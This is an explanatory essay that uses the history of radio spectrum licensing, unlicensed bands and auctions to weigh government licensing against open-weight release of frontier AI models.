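# Licensing frontier AI models or releasing them openly: what the spectrum commons debate shows

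## What licensing and open access mean for airwaves and for AI models

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that carry wireless signals, from broadcast radio to mobile calls and Wi-Fi. For about a century governments have decided who may transmit on which frequencies. They have mostly issued licenses, but they have also opened some bands to anyone with approved equipment. The spectrum commons debate is the decades-long argument among economists, lawyers and engineers over which approach works better.

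Artificial intelligence now raises a choice that looks similar. Bills in the United States would require developers to get government approval for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, run and change. Radio is a sensible place to look for evidence because its regulators tried both licensing and open access at large scale. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on basic facts about radio signals and AI models.

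### How radio signals get in each other's way

A transmitter sends out an electromagnetic wave that rises and falls in regular cycles. The wave's frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz, so a station at 100 megahertz transmits a wave with 100 million cycles per second. The transmitter adds information by varying some feature of the wave, such as its strength (AM) or its frequency (FM). Many waves reach a receiver's antenna at once. The tuner makes the receiver respond most strongly to one frequency and filters out much of the rest.

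More transmit power gives a signal more range, but it also enlarges the area in which the signal can interfere with others. In open space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter needs four times the power to reach twice as far. A 0.1-watt transmitter 10 meters away therefore delivers as much power to a receiver as a 1,000-watt transmitter one kilometer away, if the antennas and frequency are the same. Higher frequency bands have room for wider channels, which carry more data, but their signals tend to travel less far and pass less easily through walls.

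Radio waves pass through one another unharmed. The trouble arises in the receiver, as Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*, explains in a brief for a research center that discloses funding from firms on both sides of such questions. If an unwanted signal arrives on the same frequency with enough strength, the receiver can no longer pick out the one it needs. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication puts a number on the loss. The most information a channel can carry, in bits per second, is

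C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the channel in hertz, S is the power of the wanted signal and N is the power of the noise. Take a channel 20 megahertz wide in which the wanted signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise. Its ceiling is about 199 million bits per second. If a neighbor's transmissions act like extra noise and cut that ratio to 10, the ceiling drops to about 69 million. Better coding can bring a system closer to the ceiling but never above it.

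Leibovitz's *The Great Spectrum Debate* recounts a dispute between two Chicago radio stations. WGN had built an audience of more than 500,000 at 990 kilohertz when a rival, WGES, moved from 1200 to 950 kilohertz in September 1926. The two signals began to interfere, and WGN's owner sued. WGES answered that a gap of 40 kilohertz was wide enough if stations and listeners used properly tuned equipment. The defense was self-serving, but it had a point, because interference depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter, and a better filter can sometimes fix what looks like overcrowding.

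Every radio system meets some interference, so regulators have to define how much is too much. US rules define harmful interference as interference that endangers a navigation or safety service, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" another service operating under the rules. A new user who adds only a little noise does not cause harmful interference under this definition.

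Frequencies also do not run out. When one transmission ends, the channel is as good as before. Users compete to transmit on the same frequency at the same time and place, and the ways of governing a band differ in how they settle that competition.

### Four ways to govern a band

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates spectrum use by private parties and by state and local governments, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages use by federal agencies. The FCC's *Report of the Spectrum Rights and Responsibilities Working Group* (2002) sorted ways of managing spectrum into three models: command and control, exclusive use and the commons. The report described each model in its pure form, but real bands usually mix them. A fourth system, tiered sharing, was introduced later and combines parts of all three.

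Under **command and control**, the regulator decides who may use a band, for what service and with what technology. The FCC allocates a band to a type of use, writes service rules on matters such as power, assigns licenses to particular applicants, and enforces both. Congress laid the basis for this system in the Radio Act of 1927. An FM station, for example, holds a license for one frequency in one place and may use it only for broadcasting.

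The system can protect services that might be outbid for spectrum, and police and fire agencies and radio astronomers defended it for that reason in 2002. Its rules also become outdated. The FCC working group pointed to the radio links that television stations use behind the scenes around 13 gigahertz. FCC rules had kept those links from using digital modulation even though the stations had to convert to digital television.

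**Flexible-use licenses.** The holder of a flexible-use license also has exclusive rights to a band in an area, but chooses the service and the technology, and may sell or lease the right. The FCC usually auctions these licenses. Mobile phone calls typically travel over spectrum licensed this way. The working group's most successful example was the bands near 1900 megahertz that the FCC opened for "personal communications services", a new generation of mobile phones. Licensees there received large blocks of spectrum and could build any service except broadcasting, within limits that protected their neighbors.

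An exclusive license of this type covers a whole region, so a carrier can add base stations without asking permission for each. It can also manage interference inside its own network, where its own service suffers if it makes mistakes. But exclusivity is a matter of degree. Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues (2023) note in *Unassigned Spectrum* that licensees typically have to accept some other users in their bands, such as very low-power devices that spread their signals across a wide range of frequencies.

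Anyone may transmit in an unlicensed band with equipment that meets the technical rules. People can use a home Wi-Fi router, for example, without applying to the FCC. Many routers operate around 2.4 gigahertz, alongside Bluetooth headphones, cordless phones and microwave ovens. Unlicensed bands are the best-known form of spectrum commons, where many users share a band under common rules and no one has the right to exclude others.

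Unlicensed use of the airwaves is still regulated, through rules on the device. A router's manufacturer must design it to comply with Part 15 of the FCC's rules, which dates from 1938, and must obtain equipment authorization before selling it. The most important limits are on power. In an older text, the NTIA explains that low power lets regulators "overlay" such devices on bands that licensed services already occupy, though it adds that their spread had raised concerns about interference.

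Users have duties too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General conditions of operation*, the operator of an unlicensed device gains no lasting right to any frequency, must not cause harmful interference, and must accept interference from others. If an FCC representative gives notice that a device is causing harmful interference, the operator must switch it off until the fault is corrected. Many consumer products have carried a label summarizing these terms. In the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the device "must accept any interference received, including interference that may cause undesired operation". A household whose Wi-Fi slows down because of the neighbors' routers therefore has no legal complaint if those routers comply with the rules, though Bustamante and colleagues point out that it may have one against a non-compliant device.

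In **tiered sharing**, several classes of user occupy one band in order of priority. The main US example is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), around 3.5 gigahertz, whose framework the FCC approved in April 2015. According to the NTIA's *Innovation, Collaboration and Sharing in the 3.5 GHz Band* (2015), federal radar and commercial satellite users come first, followed by holders of priority licenses. Anyone with an FCC-certified device may use what is left, as long as the device does not affect the other two groups. An automated cloud-based coordinator tracks who is active, assigns channels, and withdraws them when a higher-ranking user needs the band.

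BMW runs a private CBRS network at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. PISC (2024), a coalition that campaigns for shared access, also lists Miami's airport, a Philadelphia sports arena and Fresno's school district among the users. Neenan (2026), in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*, reports that 96.3 percent of CBRS radios used the lowest tier in July 2026. That figure comes from one coordinator's data and does not show how much traffic each tier carries.

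### What it means to release a model's weights

An AI model of the kind that powers chatbots consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, software running on specialized chips processes a large body of data and adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. The code defines the model's structure, but the weights hold what the model has learned, so the code alone is of little use to someone who wants the finished system.

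A developer can offer a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then screen requests, keep logs, update the system and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights as files. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma place Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the closed end of this range and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 at the open end.

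Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change it because the weights are ordinary data on that person's machine. The usual method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. A healthcare company might fine-tune a general model on medical records to build a diagnostic tool. Nobel and colleagues also cite WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J.

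Anyone running a private copy of a model can also remove or alter its safety measures. They can leave out measures that sit outside the weights, such as filters on what users type and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to each request). They can also use further training to alter behaviors that the developer trained into the weights. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot patch or recall the copies already in circulation.

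Developers who release a model's weights often withhold the training data and training code, and a large model still needs costly hardware to run. Nobel and colleagues call systems that are open to some degree "open spectrum AI". Their "spectrum" is a range of openness, whereas in radio "open spectrum" is another name for the commons.

### Three things people call a license

The word "license" covers at least three arrangements that work differently, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

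A license can be a right to exclude others from a scarce resource. A mobile carrier's license is worth money because rivals may not transmit on the same frequencies in the same area. Such licenses are limited in number, so someone has to choose among applicants, and a market in them can develop later.

A license can also be permission to do something risky. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, and a power company needs a license to operate a nuclear reactor. The regulator checks whether the applicant meets a standard. Approving one company does not prevent the regulator from approving another, although a costly process may keep small firms out.

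In copyright, a license is the set of terms on which an owner lets other people use a work. Downloadable weights normally come with one. DeepSeek released R1 on terms that permit commercial use and modification. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate agreement, and an attached policy prohibited certain uses. These are private terms, which the owner is responsible for enforcing. A model with a permissive copyright license can still need government approval if the law requires it.

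Proposals to license AI resemble the licensing of medicines and nuclear reactors. Under them, nobody could train, deploy or release a given model until a public authority consented. The proposals would not give one developer exclusive rights to part of the field, so the auctioned spectrum license, the best-known kind in the radio debate, is a poor match for them.

Some radio rules are closer to AI model licensing. Amateur operators must pass an exam to transmit, but they get no frequency of their own and cannot lease the license to anyone. Bustamante and colleagues liken this license to a certificate of competence and compare it with the certification that unlicensed devices need. Equipment authorization also resembles prior approval of AI models because it takes place before a product reaches the public.

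Requiring permission of this sort can still prevent open release, even if it gives no one an exclusive right. Nobel and colleagues cite California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety certifications and imposed continuing duties on developers of the most capable models. In their view, open-weight developers could not have met those duties because they cannot monitor or update copies that other people hold.

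### What to ask of each case

We can compare the radio and AI cases by asking what happened to innovation, how harm to others was controlled, and whether the rules could be enforced.

Auction receipts are a poor measure of innovation because they reflect what carriers expect to earn from exclusive licenses. Westling observes that no bid captures the value of Wi-Fi, which is spread over billions of devices. A fair comparison of licensing and open access covers which products and services appeared, who could offer them and how long they had to wait for permission.

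Harm in radio mostly means that someone else's service stops working. Regulators have dealt with it by keeping transmitters apart, capping their power or giving some users priority over others. With AI models, the worry is usually what a person does with the output, such as sending a convincing phishing email, and the victim may have no connection with any other user of the model.

To enforce a rule, an authority must be able to find a breach and end it. The FCC can order the operator of a faulty device to switch it off, but it has to find the device first, and the order achieves little if millions of people are breaking the same rule. When a model runs on a developer's servers, the regulator at least knows which company to approach. Once the weights are public, copies may be on machines that neither the developer nor the regulator knows about.

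## The dispute between property rights and open access to the airwaves

For a few months in 1926 and 1927, the US government had no legal power to stop radio stations from interfering with each other. People on every side of the spectrum debate have drawn lessons from that breakdown.

### The breakdown of 1926

The Radio Act of 1912 required most radio operators to get a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The license was free and gave its holder no exclusive frequency. Congress wrote the law with telegraph messages in mind, before broadcasting arrived. The economist Thomas Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, counts 36 broadcast stations in January 1922 and 576 by the end of that year.

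Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to limit crowding on the airwaves by withholding licenses. An appeals court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse a license, but it left him some control over wavelengths and hours. Hoover kept assigning both, and his department in practice stopped processing many new applications. The number of stations stayed below 600 through August 1924.

One station Hoover restricted belonged to the Zenith Radio Corporation, outside Chicago. Its license allowed two hours of broadcasting on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. Zenith broadcast at other hours on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal district judge ruled for Zenith, holding that Congress had not given the Secretary power to add his own regulations. The judge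 also found no rule in the Act for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric. Hoover did not appeal. In July the acting attorney general advised him that the Act gave him no authority to assign channels, fix hours or limit power.

According to a federal court's 1929 account in *United States v. American*, a scramble for the best channels followed, and many new stations went up. In February 1927 Congress passed a new Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor. The commission could refuse or revoke licenses and had to award them according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

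The standard reading is that open access had failed and only regulation could repair the damage. The Supreme Court took this view in 1943, when it compared radio regulation to traffic control, and again in 1969, when it described the years before 1927 as chaos. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, gives much the same account.

Hazlett, by contrast, argues that the airwaves were fairly orderly until mid-1926 because Hoover's department was in effect protecting established stations, and that disorder came when it stopped. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) points out that the Federal Radio Commission itself later described 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development". Courts had also begun to settle disputes over frequencies. In November 1926 an Illinois judge, reasoning from trademark law and from rights to use running water, ruled that the Chicago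 station WGN had earned an interest in its frequency by investing in it and using it first. He ordered WGES, another Chicago station, to stay at least 50 kilohertz away.

Congress acted within weeks, with a joint resolution of December 8 that made licensees waive any claim to own a wavelength. The 1927 Act kept the waiver, and a court upheld it in *White v. Federal Radio Commission* the next year. The waiver is good evidence that lawmakers knew about the property option, but their reasons for rejecting it are harder to establish. Hazlett thinks they struck a bargain that gave established broadcasters protection from new competitors and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that lawmakers understood the choice, but find in the legislative record a persistent fear that a few owners would come to control political speech.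 Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, rejects the idea that property rights would have worked better and argues that its supporters overlook the constraints on decision-makers at the time.

Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, looks for evidence of motive in Congress's decision to re-enact the 1927 law in 1934, after seven years of seeing how it worked. That decision makes it unlikely that the law was a simple mistake. It is weaker evidence of whether lawmakers acted from self-interest or fear of private monopoly, since they might have renewed the law for either reason.

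Neither reading of 1926 settles the modern argument. After July 1926 a station could choose its own frequency, hours and power. Unlicensed bands today have power limits and approved equipment, so the episode tested much looser rules than those of a spectrum commons. The WGN ruling is also weak evidence, because it was a single order from a state trial judge. Congress acted about three months later, before other courts could apply the same rule to a crowded band or to signals from another state.

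### Coase's case for tradable rights

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder. The economist Ronald Coase liked the idea but was slow to accept it. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue* (Medema, 2024) quotes a 1956 lecture in which Coase worried that, because the use of one frequency affects neighboring ones, a single landlord, presumably the FCC, might have to control them all. By 1959 he had found an answer, which he published in the article "The Federal Communications Commission".

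Coase began by disputing the argument, made by officials and judges, that the government must choose who broadcasts because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. He replied that almost every resource is scarce, and that in a market economy prices usually determine who gets it. Scarcity creates a need for some way to choose among users, but it does not show that a regulator should choose.

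The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes Coase's comparison of frequencies with land. If one person could plant a crop on a field, a second could build a house over it and a third could tear down the house to make a parking lot, the result would be chaos, because nobody owned the field. Once someone owns it, anyone else who wants to use it has to pay the owner. Coase thought frequencies could work the same way, with courts defining the rights and settling disputes.

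Interference made property rights in the airwaves difficult, because one owner's broadcast can spoil another's. Coase illustrated his solution with an English case from 1879, in which a doctor sued a confectioner whose machinery shook his consulting room. Coase argued that whichever of them won in court, they could still make a deal that gave the right to the one who valued it more.

The same reasoning applies to two radio stations. Suppose station A serves a city, and station B wants to open on a nearby frequency. B would earn $300,000 a year, but its signal would cost A $200,000 in lost advertising.

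- If A has a right to clear reception, B can offer it any sum between $200,000 and $300,000. Both gain if A accepts, and B goes on the air.
- If B has a right to transmit, A would have to offer more than $300,000 to keep it silent. That is more than A stands to lose, so it makes no offer and B goes on the air.

B broadcasts under either rule, and the two stations together are $100,000 a year better off than if B stayed silent. The legal rule decides which of them gets the money. If B's broadcast were worth only $150,000, B would stay silent under either rule, because A would refuse B's best offer under the first and could pay B to stay off the air under the second.

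The stations can also bargain over equipment. Suppose a directional antenna costing $50,000 a year would steer B's signal away from A's listeners. B will buy the antenna if A holds the right, because that is cheaper than compensating A, and A will pay B to install it if B holds the right. On this view, the aim is to get the most value from the spectrum, so some interference may be worth tolerating if preventing it costs more than the harm it does.

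All this assumes that bargaining costs little. In the version without the antenna, a deal is worth $100,000 to the two stations together. If measuring the interference and drafting a contract would cost $120,000, they will not make the deal, and the outcome will depend on which station the government first gives the right to. B will broadcast if it holds the right but stay silent if A does, even though B's broadcast is worth more than the harm it would do.

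Bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. If station A were instead 40 small stations that each lost $5,000, their total loss would still be $200,000, but B would need 40 agreements. At $3,000 each, these would cost $120,000, again more than the deal is worth. Any one of the 40 could also hold out for a bigger share. The property scholar Michael Heller called this pattern, in which too many owners can block a valuable use, the "tragedy of the anticommons". If B held the right instead, and its broadcast were worth only $150,000, the 40 stations would have good reason to pay it to stop, but each would prefer that the others put up the money.

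Coase acknowledged these limits in the published article. When many people have to agree, he wrote, negotiation may become impossible in practice, and the case for general regulation grows stronger. Medema finds that Coase probably added much of this after friends objected to his draft. The economist Duncan Black pointed out that legal costs would differ with the starting point. David Cavers, a law professor, worried about blackmail, in which someone with a right to cause a nuisance might threaten to do so just to be paid not to. In radio, someone could build a transmitter just to sell a promise to switch it off.

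Coase still favored markets for spectrum because he believed that interference usually involved only a few parties. This was reasonable when the parties were broadcasters with tall towers. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2010) also stresses that he was comparing imperfect markets with an imperfect regulator. The existence of bargaining costs therefore does not prove that the FCC does better.

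Coase presented the idea to the FCC commissioners in December 1959 but did not persuade them. Hazlett (2012) reports in *Demsetzian Efficiency in Spectrum* that the first question was "Are you spoofing us? Is this all a big joke?" Congress did not allow auctions of spectrum licenses until 1993.

### The case for a spectrum commons

By then some scholars thought that cheap computing would soon make exclusive licenses obsolete. Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia University, called auctions "yesterday's heresy, today's orthodoxy, tomorrow's anachronism". He proposed that devices buy access to frequencies as they needed it, at a price that varied with demand, so that nobody would own a frequency for years at a time. Entry would be open but users would still pay, which puts his system between Coase's market and an unlicensed band.

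The legal scholar Yochai Benkler went further by questioning whether spectrum is the scarce resource at all. He began making this argument in the 1990s and restates it in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* (2012). Radio waves pass through one another unchanged, he argues, so the real limit is the computing and battery power that devices need to tell signals apart. In his view, exclusive licensing made sense when receivers were too simple to do this. As computing gets cheaper, he thinks regulators should ask which mix of devices and networks lets the most people communicate, whether or not that mix includes exclusive control of a channel.

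In *Open Spectrum* (2002), Kevin Werbach, a former FCC adviser, listed the techniques that let users share the airwaves. Spread spectrum breaks a message into pieces and sends them across many frequencies, so interference on one frequency damages only a small part of the message. In cooperative networks, devices relay each other's messages over short hops, so each can transmit at lower power. Software-defined radios can scan for an empty frequency and switch to another when a new user appears. Werbach compares the result to a crowded room, where many pairs of people can talk at once as long as nobody shouts.

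Exclusive rights can also weaken the incentive to build good receivers. If regulators judge interference by its effect on the worst receiver, manufacturers have little reason to make better ones. In a shared band, nobody can count on a clear channel, so companies have to build equipment that tolerates interference if they want satisfied customers.

In his other main argument, Benkler uses Coase's concern about transaction costs to argue against spectrum markets. When two pairs of people exchange data near each other, whether one pair interferes with the other depends on their equipment, on nearby buildings and on whether other devices can relay their signals. This can change as someone drives down the street. Buyers and sellers would have to determine from moment to moment whether there is interference, and then price it. Even defining what is for sale is complicated. Benkler cites one engineer's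 proposal for a spectrum right with seven dimensions, including the direction from which a signal arrives.

No mobile carrier runs a market in airtime among its own customers. When a cell is overloaded, the network drops or delays some calls under its own rules, regardless of who would pay most to stay connected. Benkler concludes that auctions mainly determine which company manages a band. His conclusion usefully corrects the picture of millions of users bargaining over airtime, though Coase could reply that a carrier competing for customers is likely to manage a band better than a government office.

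In *The Future of Ideas* (2001), Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, argued that inventors should be able to launch new services on the airwaves without an owner's permission, as they can on the internet. The owner of a band may reject a product because it threatens the owner's business or because the owner doesn't see its value.

### Congestion, ownership and the regulator's role

Hazlett has been the most persistent critic of this case. His first objection is that free access can cause congestion, because users have little reason to limit what they send and urgent traffic may get stuck behind trivial traffic. In a 2001 essay he imagined a brain surgeon unable to read a scan because junk email had clogged the network. Benkler answers that hospitals now use Wi-Fi extensively, including for patient monitoring.

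Hazlett and the lawyer Evan Leo later argued from physics that no receiver, however advanced, can restore information once interference has scrambled it. Their example was the ghost image on old televisions, which appears when a signal reaches the antenna both directly and by bouncing off a building. Benkler points out that newer radios make use of those reflections. A technique called MIMO (multiple input, multiple output) uses several antennas at each end to carry more data along the different paths. It is now standard in Wi-Fi and 4G networks.

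Benkler is right about the ghost image, but he answers only part of the objection. In a MIMO link, the transmitter and receiver work together, and the receiver knows what kind of signal to expect, but it has no such cooperation from a stranger's transmitter. Better equipment can separate out some unwanted signals, but the rest act as noise and lower the channel's capacity under Shannon's formula. Werbach conceded in 2002 that nobody knew the maximum capacity of an area filled with randomly placed radios.

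Another response, proposed in 2002 by the economist Gerald Faulhaber and the computer scientist David Farber, was to combine the two systems. Private owners would hold frequencies, but anyone else could transmit on them if they did not meaningfully interfere with the owner's use. This would open up idle spectrum while leaving a clear owner to bargain with when uses conflict. However, much would depend on how courts or regulators define meaningful interference, the question both sides already found hardest.

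Benkler doubts that a market would create a commons by itself, even though owners who can do whatever they like with a band could open it to the public. He describes a draft bill that staff of the US House of Representatives circulated in 2011. It would have let the FCC open a new band to unlicensed devices only if a group of manufacturers outbid everyone else for it. Future inventors could not have bid, and each existing company would have been tempted to let its rivals pay. Benkler compares this to allowing a city park only if the public outbids every developer who wants the land.

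In 2007 Jerry Brito, a lawyer, made a different argument against the commons. His argument, summarized in the Mercatus Center's *The Spectrum Commons in Theory and Practice*, starts by distinguishing a commons from open access. Under open access anyone can use a resource without limits, as stations could in late 1926. A commons needs rules, which somebody has to write and enforce. For spectrum that will be the government, and Brito expects the same slowness and lobbying that critics dislike in command and control. His main example was the FCC's attempt to create a commons at 3650 megahertz.

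Benkler accepts that a commons needs rules, just as drivers on a public highway follow traffic laws. He says that none of the scholars or advocates who support open wireless proposes to abolish regulation. The supporters disagree about who should make the rules. In *Supercommons* (2003), Werbach argues that advocates of property rights and of open access have both misunderstood what spectrum is. As Benkler summarizes Werbach's proposal, everyone would have a general privilege to transmit, and people who suffered harm could sue. Other supporters would rely on the FCC to approve devices. Benkler favored fast approval for equipment that meets standards written in an open process.

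This reply weakens Brito's conclusion but does not refute it. Capping the power of every device is a smaller task for a regulator than choosing among stations for each channel. But somebody must still set the cap, and companies will lobby over it. Benkler admits that the first rules for unlicensed use passed easily because nobody yet saw a business in them, and that lobbying has been heavy since 2002. Exclusive licenses are also subject to politics, since established holders defend them and Congress values the auction revenue.

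### From three models to a range

In June 2002 FCC chairman Michael Powell appointed a Spectrum Policy Task Force to review the whole system. Two commissioners objected that the task force might frame the debate in a way the majority did not share. One of its working groups did frame the debate, by sorting spectrum management into the three models and asking where each fits.

Drawing on the economics of bargaining, the task force favored exclusive rights where many users compete for spectrum and negotiation costs are low, and a commons where competition is weaker and those costs are higher. It reserved command and control for limited purposes such as public safety. Benkler reads the report as giving unlicensed use a secondary role, while the Mercatus Center complained that the report treated the commons as equal to property rights.

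Leibovitz found the framework useful but theoretically incomplete. Both of its tests depend on choices regulators have yet to make, since better receivers reduce scarcity and simpler rights make negotiation easier. Some bands also fit neither description. In a city center full of Wi-Fi routers, for example, demand is heavy and thousands of users could never negotiate with one another.

Later writers questioned whether property rights and the commons are separate models. In *The Wasteland*, Werbach observes that a commons is itself a system of property rights, in which everyone with an approved device has a right to transmit and nobody has a right to exclude others. It is then more useful to ask which rights people hold, and these may differ from band to band.

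In *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing*, Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss develop this idea using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel-winning political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. They place spectrum arrangements along a range. At one end, users would trade exclusive rights to tiny slices of frequency, place and time, and at the other, nobody would define or enforce any rights. Unlicensed bands, shared licenses and tiered systems fall in between.

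Their framework also covers informal agreements. Two network operators who expect to be neighbors for years may each show restraint because the other can retaliate, even without a regulator watching. Formal rights can undermine such an arrangement if they make breaking it more profitable for one side. But informal cooperation has worked best in small, similar groups, and modern spectrum users are numerous and varied. The paper suggests "unassigned" bands, a kind of private commons inside a system of flexible licenses. The framework helps a regulator compare arrangements but doesn't determine which one to choose.

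### Which claims evidence can settle

Data cannot settle some parts of this dispute. Coase's theoretical result for costless bargaining follows from its assumptions, so observations of real radio users could not refute it. Whether Congress was right in 1927 to put diversity of political voices ahead of economic efficiency is a question of values.

Other claims yield predictions. If bargaining over spectrum is cheap enough, license holders should often lease or sell parts of their rights, including to small firms with new ideas. Service in open bands should deteriorate as devices multiply if Hazlett is right about congestion, but manufacturers should respond with better radios if Werbach is right about incentives. Brito's argument implies that writing rules for a shared band should involve about as much delay and lobbying as licensing one. Benkler wrote that experience would settle the choice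 better than models could, and in 2012 he surveyed seven wireless markets to start gathering that evidence.

Such comparisons need care because regulators did not assign bands to the two systems at random. Werbach notes that 2.4 gigahertz, where Wi-Fi first became popular, was nicknamed the "junk band" because so many household devices already used it. Mobile carriers received protected channels and were allowed to use much more power. A difference in results may therefore come from the frequencies, the power limits or the kind of service, as well as from the choice between a license and open access.

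## Cellular telephony and Wi-Fi: innovation with and without licenses

Mobile phone networks and Wi-Fi are the best-known products of licensed and unlicensed spectrum, respectively. Each took at least fifteen years to go from the first official study to a commercial product. The delays had different causes, and only some of those causes involved whether users needed a license.

### Why cellular service took so long

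AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, began offering car telephones in 1946. A caller picked a free channel by hand and asked an operator to place the call. One powerful transmitter served callers up to about 50 miles away, and nobody else in that area could use the channel until the call ended. Customers in New York City could wait years for service, according to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a history written with help from two veterans of AT&T's cellular work.

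AT&T's cellular design, filed with the FCC in December 1971, divided a city into small areas, or cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Cells a few miles apart could use the same channel for different calls. When a car crossed into another cell, a computer-controlled switch moved the call to a new channel. The operator could add capacity by splitting cells, and AT&T proposed to start with a radius of about ten miles and shrink it to as little as one. That would multiply the number of cells in a given area by about 100, and the number of calls the same channels could carry would rise roughly in proportion.

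In 1968 the FCC asked whether to take part of the UHF television band for mobile radio. Broadcasters objected, but in 1970 the FCC set aside 64 megahertz for cellular service. The companies that hoped to use the spectrum then fought over it. Motorola, the main supplier of two-way radios to private users such as taxi companies, generally wanted more channels for those users and disputed AT&T's engineering. Small mobile-telephone companies that competed with the phone companies objected to a plan for one cellular system per city because they expected AT&T's companies to win every license.

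They sued and lost in 1976, but the FCC kept revising its plan. In 1982 it settled on two systems per city, one for the local phone company and one for a competitor, with 20 megahertz each. The first commercial system in the United States opened in Chicago in October 1983. Japan and the Nordic countries already had cellular networks.

Nobody could apply for a commercial license until June 1982, about fourteen years after the inquiry began. Most of the delay therefore came from a dispute over what the band was for, before any choice among applicants. Broadcasters would presumably also have fought a plan to open the same channels to unlicensed devices, so exclusive licensing does not explain all of the delay.

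Licensing accounted for some of the delay in cellular service. Because only one license was on offer in each city, any company that expected to lose had a reason to go to court. The appeals court noted in 1976 that competing applications would lead to long hearings in virtually every large city.

### What the delay cost

In a 1991 study published by the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelly put the US economy's loss from the delay at more than $86 billion. Kwerel and Williams cite this figure in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* to argue for tradable licenses. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman put the loss closer to $100 billion, with more than $25 billion lost in a single year.

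Hausman's method starts from the price at which nobody would buy a service, which he calls the virtual price. Before the service exists, customers are in the same position as if it cost that much. The yearly benefit of introducing it is then roughly

benefit ≈ ½ × Q × (P* − P)

where Q is the quantity sold in a year, P is the actual price and P* is the virtual price. Suppose a million people pay $500 a year for a mobile phone, and the last of them would give it up at $1,500. The service is worth about $500 million a year to them beyond what they pay, and a five-year delay would cost them about $2.5 billion if demand stayed the same.

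Economists cannot observe the virtual price, so they estimate it from how sales respond to ordinary price changes. Hausman did this for voicemail, using prices of $2.80 to $11 a month in 18 states. He estimated that a 1 percent price increase reduced sales by about 1.6 percent. With the type of demand curve he used, and ignoring income effects, the benefit equals customers' spending divided by one less than that number, or about 1.6 times spending. If the true response were 1.3 percent, the benefit would be about 3.3 times spending. He estimated the benefit of voicemail in 1994 at $1.27 billion, with a standard error of $0.61 billion.

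Hausman valued cellular service with the same general method, so his estimate, too, depends on how customers would behave at prices nobody ever charged. It also depends on when service could otherwise have started. AT&T's design relied on microprocessors and software-controlled switches, which were new in the early 1970s, and a network built then might have been expensive and small. The foreign systems are better evidence that the United States could have started at least a few years sooner. The loss was probably large, but neither total is precise. Both measure the loss from having no service, so they don't show whether exclusive licenses were the right way to provide it.

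### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

The FCC traditionally chose among rival applicants by comparative hearing, in which an administrative law judge weighed their merits. It received 194 applications for cellular licenses in the 30 largest markets and 567 for those in the markets ranked 61 to 90. In each city it reserved one of the two licenses for the local phone company, and AT&T and the other phone companies mostly settled their competing claims by forming partnerships. Awarding the other license in the top 30 markets took an average of two years, even though the FCC had streamlined its hearings.

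Congress authorized lotteries in 1982, and the FCC adopted them for the remaining cellular markets. Applying became cheap because the FCC charged no fee until 1987 and firms known as application mills sold standard forms. Kwerel and Williams, who both worked at the FCC, report nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses, so many that shelves broke at the agency's processing center in Gettysburg. Many applicants had no plan to build a network and hoped to win a license and sell it to someone who did. The average time to award a license fell but was still more than a year, and the last drawing took place over six years after the decision to use lotteries.

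Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and they began in July 1994. The FCC later reported that hearings had taken 720 days on average, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The FCC was describing its own program, and the three methods covered different services in different years. The ranking still makes sense, because an auction discourages people who would apply only for the chance of a free license, and the FCC does not have to judge whose business plan is best.

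*Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) reports that by February 2001 the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion. Critics worried that carriers would pass this cost on to customers. Kwerel and Strack, writing as FCC officials, replied that a carrier sets its prices by what customers will pay and what its competitors charge. The money it paid for a license is already spent whatever price it sets, so having paid more does not let it charge more, just as a landlord who paid too much for a building cannot charge more than the market rent.

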